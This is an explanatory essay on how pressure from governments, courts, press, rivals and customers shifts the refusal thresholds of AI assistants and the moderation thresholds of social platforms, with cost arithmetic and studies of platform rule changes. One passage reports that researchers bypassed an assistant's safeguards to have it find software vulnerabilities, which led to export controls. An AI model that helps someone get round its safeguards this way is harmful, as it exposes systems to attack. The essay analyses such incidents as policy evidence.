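# How External Pressure Moves the Safety Thresholds of AI Assistants

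## What a safety threshold is, on a platform and in an AI assistant

A company that runs a social platform decides which posts to block, and a company that runs an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, decides which requests the assistant will refuse. Both decisions depend on a harm threshold, the level of expected harm above which the company blocks the post or has the assistant refuse. Expected harm depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, most people who ask which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed want to avoid mixing them, but a very few want the gas. The company cannot tell which of them is asking, so it sets a threshold and accepts that some decisions will be wrong.

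Companies often loosen their safety thresholds to allow more or tighten them to allow less. Many of these changes follow external pressure, meaning a demand or incentive from outside the company. Social platforms have faced such pressure for two decades, and AI assistants have faced it for about four years.

### The layers of a threshold

A platform's safety threshold has several layers, and the written policy is only the top one. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes these layers in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which draws on two years of talks with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The published policy tells users what the platform allows. Some companies also give their moderators longer internal guidelines, with more definitions and exceptions, and may never publish them. Next, automated filters called classifiers score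 each post for the likelihood that it breaks a rule. If the score passes a cut-off, the platform may remove the post within seconds. Other suspect posts wait for a human moderator, often while people can still see them. The last layer is the number of moderators. Ofcom points out that moderators who finished their queue could always move on to posts with lower scores, so how far down they check depends on the budget.

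Enforcement, meaning what the company actually blocks, can change while the written rule stays the same. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when fewer moderators were working, some platforms let classifiers remove more posts without human review. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, deliberately did something similar after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. It lowered the cut-off at which its classifier for violent and graphic images removed posts from Israel and Gaza. Meta funds the Oversight Board to review its moderation, and the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 explains that the change made Meta less likely to miss a post that broke the rule but more likely to remove one that did not. The removed posts included a video of dead and injured people near a Gaza hospital, which Meta later restored. Meta meant the lower cut-off to be temporary but had not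 restored the earlier one by December 11.

An AI assistant has versions of all these layers, plus training. Its written rule is a usage policy or a model specification, which is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", roughly an answer that helps without the dangerous part. Changing this text does not by itself change how the assistant behaves. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the spec as "an interface, not an implementation", usually written up to three months ahead of what the models do, and concedes that training may lag behind.

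Training changes the model itself. The developer feeds it examples and feedback until it tends to decline some requests and help with others. The result is spread over billions of numbers, and no single setting controls how the model handles a topic such as weapons. Around the trained model, the company adds a system prompt, or standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, and classifiers, which here are smaller AI models that read the request, the answer or both. Classifiers can stop an answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Afterwards, the company can look for patterns of misuse across accounts. All of this takes staff, time and computing power. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, says most teams economize by showing the user an answer while the check on it is still running, betting that most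 answers are fine.

Some layers can be changed much faster than others. A company can change a filter's cut-off in a day, and Google even lets its customers choose their own. According to *Safety settings*, Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini, each request can carry its own threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, from off to blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe. (Developers can't turn off the blocks that protect children.) In mid-2024 the default was still a mid-level filter in every category. For Gemini 2.5 and later models the default is off, which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety". Google loosened the filter on the theory that the model itself now prevented unsafe output, so nobody could tell from the filter setting alone whether Gemini had become more permissive overall.

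System prompts are nearly as quick to change. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It dealt with most of the problem by editing the Claude app's system prompt and left changes in training to future releases. Changes to trained behaviour mostly arrive with a new model version.

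Loosening an assistant's system prompt is quicker than retraining the model, but it may change the assistant's behavior less. In notes from a Harvard course on AI safety, Yang and Crosier Samuel describe an experiment in which Hugh Van Deventer ran an ordinary and a safety-trained version of one small open model under system prompts ranging from none to a list of thirty rules. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt, and the pattern held when he added other safety-trained models. The experiment was a class exercise, so its results should not carry much weight.

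Filters are separate from the trained model, so a company can sell the same model behind two different ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two share identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards in fields such as biology and is directly available only to vetted people and organisations. The Forum AI essay argues that good judgment belongs in training, and that heavy reliance on an output filter is a sign of an earlier fault. That seems right for everyday questions, but less so where the proper answer depends on who is asking and the model has no way to find out. In those cases, a company can lift a filter for a laboratory it has verified more easily than it can remove a trained habit.

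### Two kinds of error

A threshold in any layer produces false negatives (harmful requests that get through) and false positives (harmless requests that the company stops). When an assistant declines a request that the company's rules allow, this is usually called over-refusal. Ofcom notes that providers can often adjust a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind if they accept more of the other.

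Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. A strict setting refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. A loose setting refuses 70% and 0.5%.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| Loose | 3,000 | 4,950 |

Loosening the filter lets through 2,000 more harmful requests and avoids refusing 14,850 harmless ones, a bit more than seven for each harmful one. The strict setting refuses 28,800 requests in all, and more than two thirds of those are harmless, even though the filter wrongly refuses only one harmless request in fifty. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even this small error rate accounts for most of the refusals.

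Whether the looser setting is better depends on how serious each kind of error is, not just on the number of errors. Most people would accept it if the 2,000 extra requests were for insults to put in a comic sketch, but hardly anyone would if they were for help with growing a pathogen. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so neither loosening nor tightening is good or bad in itself. Readers who learn only that a company has "weakened" its safeguards have half of what they need to judge the change.

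*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch requests that are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it put the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average, but the filter blocked almost all biology queries, so biologists were affected far more than the typical user.

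Measuring only one of the errors is misleading. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on both, the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A reader who saw only the refusal result would think the model had improved.

A better filter could avoid this trade-off. One that refused 90% of the harmful requests and only 0.5% of the harmless ones would spare the same 14,850 people without letting any more harmful requests through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. Over several weeks that summer, the company rewrote the rules from which its biology classifier learns, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier while leaving Fable 5 itself unchanged. Cases in which a biology question sent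 the user to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company gives no such figure for harmful questions that get through, only an assurance that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content (content that can be used for good or harm). The update was probably mostly better technology, with some narrowing of the safety margin, but an outsider cannot tell how much of each.

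### Everyday content and catastrophic risk

The thresholds described so far apply to single requests, and most concern everyday content: sex, self-harm, hate, and questions about weapons. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) describes a recent example. The new limits apply even when a teenager's question "appears harmless", so OpenAI has chosen to accept more false positives for this group.

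Some everyday thresholds are firmer than others. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the assistant will generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help with a bomb whatever the instructions.

A capability threshold, by contrast, applies to a whole model and marks a level of dangerous ability at which the developer owes stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find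 unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

Anthropic uses two such levels in biology and chemistry. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

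That uncertainty is typical. A company can count everyday errors, at least roughly, by sampling its millions of requests. It hopes never to see a case of catastrophic harm, so it relies on tests and judgment for that risk, and one mistake could outweigh all the benefits of fewer refusals. But a threshold for catastrophic risk also affects everyday use. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and this led to an annoyance for users, whose questions about lab results went to a weaker model.

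### Where pressure comes from, and what else moves a threshold

Outside pressure on these companies comes from governments, courts, the press, advertisers, customers, users, investors and rivals. *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by TSPA, the field's professional association, describes how, as social media grew, the public, the media and regulators paid attention to what platforms removed or failed to remove, and platforms faced accusations of bias. Advertisers want their brands kept away from certain content, which Ofcom mentions as one reason a platform might ban all nudity, even when it is harmless. Courts have begun to matter for assistants too. Forum AI's essay recounts a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the case settled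 in early 2026.

Pressure can also reduce caution. Users complain about refusals, and a rival whose assistant refuses less can win them over. In the lecture that Yang and Crosier Samuel summarise, Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, described platforms as caught on a pendulum between critics angry about harmful content and others angry about being silenced.

New evidence about harm and better technology can also move a threshold without external pressure. Platforms revise their rules when their own specialists find a new pattern of abuse, and OpenAI lists problems noticed in development and testing among the usual reasons for changing its Model Spec. The retrained biology filter is an example of a change due to better technology. Both causes matter for any estimate of how stable thresholds are, because a company that loosens a rule after learning that the rule prevented little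 harm has not yielded to pressure.

In practice, evidence and outside pressure can arrive together. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Within weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls. The Amazon report was some evidence of danger, but when Anthropic tested the technique, many weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that Fable 5 had added little danger. Anthropic has an obvious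 interest in that reading, and the officials evidently took the report more seriously. If the company's tests are right, though, the evidence alone would hardly have justified the extra false alarms, and most of the tightening was a response to the order.

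## Why companies move thresholds, and how far assistants should resemble platforms

The export controls of June 2026 made the consequences of missing a harmful request worse for Anthropic. Simple arithmetic shows how far such a change should move a threshold.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful. Answering a harmful request costs the company *H*, blocking a harmless one costs it *B*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the company answers, its expected cost is *pH*. If it blocks, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

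*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

This is a case of the minimum expected cost principle, which says to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if that means treating a case as something it probably isn't. For example, a company with a cut-off of 0.10 blocks a request that is 88% likely to be harmless, because the 12% chance of harm exceeds the cut-off. SLDS LMU, a machine-learning group at the University of Munich, teaches the principle in its lecture slides, and the usual reference is Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

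| Situation | *B* | *H* | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Scandal over a harmful answer | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Backlash against censorship | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Both at once, doubling each cost | 2 | 18 | 0.10 |

If a request has a 7% chance of being harmful, the company's average loss in the quiet period is 0.63 from answering and 0.93 from blocking, so it answers. After the scandal, the average loss from answering rises to 1.33 and the company blocks, though nobody has learned anything new about the request or its sender. The last row of the table shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a company that takes equal criticism from both sides may not move it.

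Both costs are costs to the company. Harm to other people counts toward *H* only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business, or if the managers care about it for its own sake. Pressure can therefore improve a threshold, because a company that had been ignoring a real danger may start to count it once victims sue.

*B* is harder to see than *H* because a person who gets no answer often just leaves. *UtilityBench* (2026) treats each needless refusal, where a model declines a question it could have answered, as an unresolved request that uses up limited capacity for follow-up. It proves that capping the number of needless refusals is equivalent to assigning a fixed penalty to each one. The paper is about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones. A manager who orders the refusal rate down has raised *B*, even if no one specifies a penalty.

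Refusal data can show whether a model's threshold moved or its filter improved. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two changes with two measures from signal detection theory, both calculated from the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. The first, *d′*, measures how well the refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, *c*, measures where the threshold is, and a lower *c* means more refusals. If *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, *d′* is *z*(harmful share) minus *z*(harmless share), and *c* is minus half the sum of those two *z* values.

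The strict filter described earlier refused 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of 3.3 and a *c* of 0.39. The loose filter refused 70% and 0.5%, which gives a *d′* of 3.1 and a *c* of 1.03. Loosening the filter changed its threshold (*c*) a lot but hardly changed its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (*d′*). A better filter that refused 90% and 0.5% would have a *d′* of 3.9. So if a company merely gives way to pressure, *c* should change while *d′* stays roughly constant.

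The cost rule makes several assumptions that can fail. One is that the company knows *p*, or at least has a classifier whose scores track it. *RISA* (2026), a study of how to correct language models' refusals, found that raising the score required for a refusal slightly reduced over-refusal but could also make models less safe on harmful prompts. It also found that the setting had to be calibrated separately for each model, so the same cut-off score can set different thresholds on different models.

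The rule also allows only two options, while an assistant can often give part of an answer. Suppose the company's loss from a partial answer is 0.2 if the request is harmless and 2 if it is harmful. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the company should answer fully up to a probability of harm of about 3%, answer partially up to about 29%, and refuse above that. Refusals fall, but counting only refusals would miss that the company has become stricter with requests between 3% and 10%, which it used to answer in full.

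Finally, a thousand risky answers may have no consequences for a company, and the next one may lead to a death and a lawsuit. Managers are therefore likely to underreact for months and then overreact.

When the harm is catastrophic, ordinary pressure should matter much less. If *H* is 999,999 and *B* is 1, the cut-off is one in a million. A backlash that triples *B* raises the cut-off to about three in a million, and the company still blocks nearly everything it suspects.

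### Why platforms moderate at all

For American platforms, the law kept *H* low. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects them from liability for what users post and leaves them free to remove posts. Platforms built elaborate rulebooks even though they could have removed very little, and the people who wrote the first rulebooks have explained why in interviews.

Nicole Wong, a lawyer at Google, took charge of YouTube's policies after Google bought the site in 2006. Jud Hoffman and Dave Willner did similar work at Facebook a few years later. All three started from American free-speech norms and leaned toward leaving posts up. They also felt some responsibility for what their sites became, but money seems to have mattered most. Platforms earn advertising revenue from the time people spend on them, and people leave a site full of abuse and lose trust in one that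 deletes too much. In effect, these companies were already applying the cost rule, and they measured both costs in users' attention.

Who complains can matter more than how many people complain. In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which a Norwegian author had posted. Its moderators had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before. This time a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister also posted it, and Facebook removed their copies. The editor protested on his front page. *B* had risen sharply even though the photograph was the same, and within hours Facebook promised to rewrite the rule.

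Companies sometimes resist pressure. In 2012 the Obama administration asked YouTube to reconsider hosting *Innocence of Muslims*, a video mocking Muhammad that had set off violent protests abroad. YouTube kept it up but temporarily blocked it in Libya and Egypt, and Facebook left it up too. Companies can also yield in just one country. When Thailand threatened to block YouTube in 2006 over videos insulting its king, Wong's team hid the videos from viewers in Thailand, except for those that criticized the military. A local block is an easy concession because it satisfies the government and annoys relatively few users.

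### When blocking prevents harm

The argument so far assumes that blocking something prevents the harm. In *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*, the economists Kominers and Shapiro (2024) model when it does.

In their model, a sender posts a message about whether some claim is true and about a practical detail called the key, such as an address. Either part may be false, and a moderator can block one or both. The reader sees what is left and decides whether to act on it. A reader who acts gains (1 − *γ*) + *γk* if the claim is true and loses the same amount if it is false, where *k* is 1 if the reader has the right key and 0 otherwise. The parameter *γ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the key matters. At *γ* = 0.9, a reader who acts on a false claim loses 1 with the right key but only 0.1 without it.

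Now suppose that readers can't see the moderator's policy and may not trust it. A post calls an official corrupt and gives her home address, and *γ* is 1, so nobody can act without the address. Blocking the address then works whatever readers believe, because even readers who take the block as proof that she is corrupt still don't know where she lives.

At the other extreme, *γ* is 0 and all the harm comes from what readers believe. For example, a post might falsely warn that genetically modified food is dangerous. If the platform deletes it, readers who suspect the platform of serving agribusiness may treat the deletion as confirmation and avoid the food even more. Kominers and Shapiro prove that in this case no blocking policy is sure to leave readers at least as well off, even if the moderator knows the truth. Blocking false claims can help when readers know the policy and trust the moderator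 to apply it.

This matters for stability because readers have reason to be suspicious of a platform that visibly moves its thresholds to please a government or its advertisers. Its rules against false beliefs then prevent less harm but still draw complaints about censorship, so they are the obvious rules to drop.

In *Robust Content Moderation*, which replaces the earlier paper, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) show more generally that a moderator can reliably change what readers do only by removing information that readers can't reconstruct. Blocking bomb-making instructions can meet that test if the moderator also catches disguised versions, such as instructions in cipher. But if the same instructions would also help someone make a harmless fertilizer, blocking them prevents that too, so over-refusal remains a problem in this model.

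They then compared the theory with the published rules of 13 large platforms up to April 2024. Most platforms had rules on personal information, copyright and spam at launch or soon after. Rules against misinformation generally came later. The rarest category was third-party fact-checking, which adds information to a post without removing any. X and Meta have since ended it or cut it back sharply.

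The fit is looser than it first looks. Most platforms' rules on nudity and harassment are also as old as the platforms, and these often concern how people express themselves, so the theory has to account for them separately. Fact-checking is also expensive, as Kominers and Shapiro acknowledge. And they counted a platform as having a rule in most categories if a single sentence of its policy matched, so their timeline shows whether a rule survived but not whether its threshold moved. (Kominers is also a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in online platforms.)

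They think the problem is harder for AI models in one way, because a language model can easily encode and decode text, so a filter has to catch many more disguises. It is easier in another way, because a developer can in principle leave bomb-making out of the training data so that the model never learns it, though this is difficult in practice and can make the model worse. They also suggest that newspaper readers trust editors more than users trust platforms, because the readers chose the newspaper. People also choose their assistant, so an assistant that declines to repeat a falsehood may be more persuasive than a platform that deletes one.

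### Promises that become expensive

The cost rule describes a company that can reset its threshold whenever it likes. Companies often promise not to, but they may still break a promise that was sincere and sensible when they made it.

Suppose a company promises a safeguard that it expects to cost 2. The promise earns it goodwill worth 5 among regulators, customers and staff, so the promise is worth making. Then a rival releases a product without the safeguard, and keeping the promise now costs 8 in lost sales. The company has already benefited from the goodwill, so if breaking the promise costs only 3 in bad press, the company saves 5 by breaking it. This commitment problem hurts the company as well as the public, because outsiders who expect the promise to be broken will give the company little goodwill for making it.

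The example works only if the reward comes early and the cost comes late. If customers renew every year because of the safeguard and would leave without it, the reward keeps coming, and the company may lose more than 8 by breaking the promise. A court that can impose a large enough penalty has the same effect.

Arrangements a company sets up for itself are especially easy to undo. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, recall that Elon Musk announced a diverse content moderation body when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the company's existing council two months later.

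Meta's Oversight Board, on which both Carozza and Nossel sit, is a more serious attempt to put decisions out of the company's control. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point*, part of a book on platform governance, argues that if people trust the Board to decide fairly, it could shield Meta from political pressure, partly by taking the blame for unpopular decisions. Swings in *B* and *H* would then affect Meta's managers less, but only for the decisions the Board controls.

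### Matching the weakest rival

Competition can weaken safeguards even when most companies would prefer to keep them. Suppose three firms have safeguards of strength 9, 7 and 4, and each will lower its own to match its weakest rival. The firms at 9 and 7 drop to 4, while the firm at 4 has no weaker rival and stays there. Moving gradually only delays this. If the strongest firm closes half the gap at each step, it goes from 9 to 6.5 to 5.25 and continues toward 4. If a newcomer entered at 2, the others would drop to 2, and because firms match only downward, they would stay there even if the newcomer later failed.

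Some AI developers have written a conditional version of this into their safety frameworks as a competitor clause. A reasonable argument for matching is that refusing a question prevents less harm if a rival's assistant will answer it anyway. Kominers and Shapiro make a similar point about platforms, which cannot stop a determined bomb-maker who can get the same instructions elsewhere. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is less capable or harder to get, and a company that answers may still have to pay damages for the harm.

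The matching problem assumes that customers prefer weaker safeguards, that firms can see what their rivals do, and that no law sets a minimum. A legal minimum of 6 would raise the weakest firm to 6 and keep the others from falling below it. If customers pay for caution, firms may not start weakening their safeguards at all. A firm at 9 should stay there if matching a weaker rival would gain it 2 from impatient users but lose it 3 from hospitals and banks. Advertisers who dislike appearing next to abuse can even give platforms a reason to copy the strictest one.

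Firms might also settle on different thresholds and keep different customers. In the mid-1990s, the legal scholar David Post predicted a "market for rules" in which people would choose the network whose rules they liked. Twitter's history only partly fits his prediction. Some users left over harassment, but others stayed and demanded stricter rules.

### Does platform history carry over to assistants?

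Platform history is a guide to assistants only if similar costs drive both. Three parts of the comparison hold up well.

Assistants face the same kinds of pressure as platforms. Carozza and Nossel cite alarm about suicidal teenagers, defamation claims, and the difficulty of writing rules for users worldwide. According to Forum AI's essay, Meta's generative-AI team faced all at once the tensions that social media had met over fifteen years. If that is right, assistants' thresholds may swing more often than platforms' did.

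Private companies write most of the rules for both social media platforms and AI assistants. In late 2025, Carozza and Nossel found that Meta AI's use policy was just over three pages long, compared with about 80 pages for Meta's social media standards, and that OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words. Their figure for OpenAI excludes its Model Spec, which is much longer. Still, a short rule leaves more to the judgment of the staff who apply it, and that judgment can shift under pressure while the text stays the same.

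Platforms' rules are also easy to revise. Their internal rulebooks changed much more often than the public versions. A manual for Facebook's contract moderators, leaked in 2012, lists changes since the previous version, including a new threshold for credible threats. An assistant's system prompt and filters are easy to revise too, though thresholds that depend on its training should be somewhat more stable.

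The most basic difference between assistants and platforms is that an assistant's answer is the company's own product. Carozza and Nossel observe that disputes over social media are mainly about what users may post, while disputes over chatbots are about what the company tells the user. A harmful answer therefore reflects worse on the company than a stranger's post would, and a refusal on a political subject looks like the company's own opinion. Since both can do the company more damage, the damage from either can also vary more, which should make thresholds less stable than on platforms.

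Assistants also lack a compromise that platforms have. Forum AI explains that a platform can host a post but decline to recommend it or run advertising on it, whereas an assistant produces a single response. Partial answers are a limited substitute. Most conversations with an assistant are private, so most bad answers never become scandals. Companies should therefore face pressure less often but be more surprised when it comes, since they may first hear of a pattern from a reporter or a lawyer.

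Liability is the difference most likely to make assistants more cautious than platforms. Carozza and Nossel write that legal experts largely agree that chatbot output will not get the protection Section 230 gives to user posts, but the question is not settled. Forum AI mentions that Air Canada lost before a civil tribunal after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Forum AI still expects higher courts to consider whether AI output counts as speech and whether companies owe damages for it as a product.

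If liability does apply, it should raise *H* and keep it up, because the risk of a lawsuit remains after press attention moves on. It also pushes mostly toward caution, because a family can sue over an answer that contributed to a death, but a user who gets a needless refusal has little to sue about. So liability should tighten thresholds, keep them tight and increase over-refusal, mainly where a court can identify a victim and an injury. It should do much less about diffuse harms such as political polarization. Congress could remove this source of stability by passing a law for AI similar to Section 230.

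Social platforms earn their money mainly from advertising, while many businesses pay AI companies directly to use their models, so AI developers depend less on advertisers. Businesses that have built products on a model also want its behavior to stay the same, which favors stable thresholds. But direct payment makes refusals more expensive, because a customer whose software stops working over a false alarm can switch to another provider. A very large customer may also be able to negotiate a looser threshold. Customers will pay for different levels of caution, with a children's tutoring service wanting more than a security firm. The likely result is a stable default with looser versions for selected customers, so a single public threshold will describe less and less of what the company allows.

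Finally, some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A platform can tighten a loose rule for every user the next day, but a developer that publishes a stricter open-weight model can't recall the earlier copies, which people can also retrain to refuse less. Because this loosening is permanent, developers have good reason to be careful before release. Open-weight releases also affect companies that keep their weights private. In the matching problem, the weakest rival might eventually tighten its threshold, but a downloaded model stays available as it was released. As open-weight models become more capable, each refusal by a closed assistant prevents less harm, and the case for loosening grows.

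On balance, assistants should resemble platforms most closely on contested everyday subjects such as politics and adult content, where lawsuits are a weak threat and customers disagree. They should resemble platforms least where liability is strong or a single mistake could be catastrophic. That leads to four predictions:

1. Thresholds will move in both directions, tightening after scandals over harm and loosening after complaints of censorship, often with no new evidence about harm. In repeated tests of an assistant, *c* should shift while *d′* stays about the same. If most changes instead follow new research or better filters, pressure matters less than the cost rule implies.
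2. Rules against giving people the means to do serious harm, such as weapons instructions or a private address, will move less than rules about opinions, misinformation or sexual content. Similar swings in both groups would count against this.
3. Companies will weaken voluntary safety promises when a rival releases a comparable product with fewer safeguards, and will seldom restore them afterward. Promises backed by legal penalties or by customers who pay for caution should last longer. A company that keeps a costly promise with neither kind of backing would be a counterexample.
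4. On subjects where users or their families can sue, such as self-harm, assistants will tighten and stay tight even when platforms are loosening. If assistants loosen on those subjects as soon as the headlines fade, liability is a weaker brake than it appears.

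## Statistical studies of how often platforms rewrite their rules

If external pressure moves platforms' thresholds, some of the changes should appear in their published rules. Researchers can use archived versions to compare the dates of rule changes with outside events. Most count how often the text changed, and far fewer record whether the new text allowed more or less.

### Archives of old rules

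Contracts usually change slowly. Drafters of sovereign bonds and merger agreements, for example, tend to reuse old clauses even when conditions favor new ones. *Introducing a New Longitudinal Corpus of Digital Contracts, 1999-2025* (Samples, Ireland and Beelen, 2026) found the opposite for platforms' terms of use, the contract that users accept when they sign up. The fifty platforms in its corpus of 861 versions updated their terms 1.42 times a year on average, sometimes with a major rewrite. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) suggests that these terms change more often because companies can revise them alone and at little cost.

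Platforms usually put their rules about hate or nudity in separate community guidelines. Researchers at the University of Bremen run the Platform Governance Archive, which collects these guidelines as well as terms of service and privacy policies. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin created the archive in 2021 with the rules of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. HIIG's *From disinformation to hate speech* announced a larger version with 79 policies from 18 platforms and daily updates.

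For earlier years, the archive's researchers rebuilt the record from the Wayback Machine, a public store of dated copies of web pages. Each copy is dated when the Wayback Machine saved it, which may be later than when the company changed the page. If the March 1 copy has the old rule and the March 20 copy has the new one, the company made the change sometime between those dates. A rule that the company introduced and withdrew in that period would not appear in either copy.

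The archive also contains only public documents, so it misses changes in moderators' internal guidelines and in enforcement.

### Bad press and the next rewrite

Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, used the archive to test whether platforms change their rules after bad press. They counted 252 substantial changes between January 2007 and early 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. That averages one change every two months per platform, and about one every six weeks at Facebook.

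To measure press coverage, the researchers collected articles from 26 American and British news outlets. They kept 19,560 that named one of the platforms in the headline and were about the company itself rather than something that happened on its site. A language model then classified each article by whether it criticized the company. The model's labels matched human labels on about 80% of test sentences, which is decent but leaves many mistakes. About a third of the articles were classified as negative. The great majority of those were about Facebook, and negative coverage rose noticeably after 2018.

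One critical article seldom forces a company to act, so Marchal and colleagues counted all the negative articles since the platform's last rule change. Suppose a platform gets three negative articles in one week, five in the next and none in the third. Its running total goes from 3 to 8 and stays there. If the platform then rewrites its privacy policy, the total returns to zero, on the assumption that the change has relieved the pressure. The model uses the total from a week earlier to give the company time to respond.

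They analyzed the data with a recurrent-event survival model. Survival models come from medicine, where they estimate how soon patients die or fall ill. The recurrent-event kind handles events that can happen to the same patient more than once. Here the event is a rule change, and the model measures the time since the previous one.

The model's results are hazard ratios. The hazard is the rate at which changes happen at a given moment, for a platform that has made none since its clock restarted. A hazard ratio divides one hazard by another, so a ratio of 2 means changes come twice as fast, 0.5 means half as fast, and 1 means no difference.

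For negative coverage the ratio was 1.06, so each extra unit was associated with a 6% relative increase in the rate of rule changes. If a platform had a 5% chance of changing its rules in the coming week, one more unit would correspond to a chance of about 5.3%. Ten more units would multiply the rate by 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 9%.

| Since the platform's last change | Hazard ratio | Rate after ten more units |
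|---|---|---|
| Negative coverage | 1.06 | 1.79 times |
| Non-negative coverage | 0.97 | 0.74 times |
| Total coverage | 0.98 | 0.82 times |
| News of regulatory action | 0.87 | 0.25 times |
| Any change by a competitor (yes or no) | 0.68 | not applicable |

The formula shouldn't be pushed far, since a hundred units of negative coverage would imply a rate nearly 340 times as high.

Marchal and colleagues expected a company's income to affect its response to bad press, but they found no significant evidence of this. Articles that criticized a platform's policies or strategy had a ratio of 1.05, so they mattered no more than bad press in general. This fits better with companies responding to damage to their reputation, whatever its cause, than with companies changing rules because a journalist has pointed out a fault in them.

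The effect of negative coverage was strongest in the first three months after a platform's last rule change and lasted until about week 32. After that, more negative coverage was associated with a lower rate of change, though this estimate was much less certain. Platforms changed their rules every two months on average, so few gaps lasted that long. Companies that had made no changes after eight months of criticism may well have decided not to respond to it.

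### Testing the inference

Marchal and colleagues did not record whether each change loosened or tightened the rules, which is the study's most serious limitation for estimating how stable thresholds are. Bad press can push rules in either direction, and the hazard ratio could have been 1.06 even if every change had tightened them. The study gives some support to the idea that pressure changes written rules, but none to the prediction that they alternately loosen and tighten.

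It also mixes privacy terms with rules about speech. For YouTube, Marchal and colleagues tracked the terms of service and the privacy policy but not the community guidelines, which contain most of the platform's rules on what users may post. Samples and colleagues' *Longitudinal Digital Terms Corpus* has 16 versions of YouTube's terms from 2005 to 2025, and therefore 15 changes. If the two collections count changes in the same way, at least 21 of the 36 changes that Marchal and colleagues counted for YouTube were to its privacy policy.

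The association between critical coverage and policy changes could be misleading. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and critical coverage rose. Two months later the European Union's data protection law took effect, and companies across the industry rewrote their privacy policies to comply. Critical coverage and privacy changes would have risen together that spring even if the coverage had not influenced any company. The model includes news of regulatory action against each platform, but that is a poor measure of a law that applied to everyone and had a deadline set years in advance.

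Imprecise dates can also make criticism of a rule change look like its cause. If the first saved copy of a new rule is two weeks late, critical articles from those two weeks count as pressure before the change, although they may be complaints about it. Companies also sometimes announce new terms before they take effect, which gives critics time to object first. Marchal and colleagues checked for the reverse effect and found that rule changes did not significantly alter negative coverage one to four weeks later. That test covers only the weeks after the recorded date, so it does not rule out criticism between the announcement and that date.

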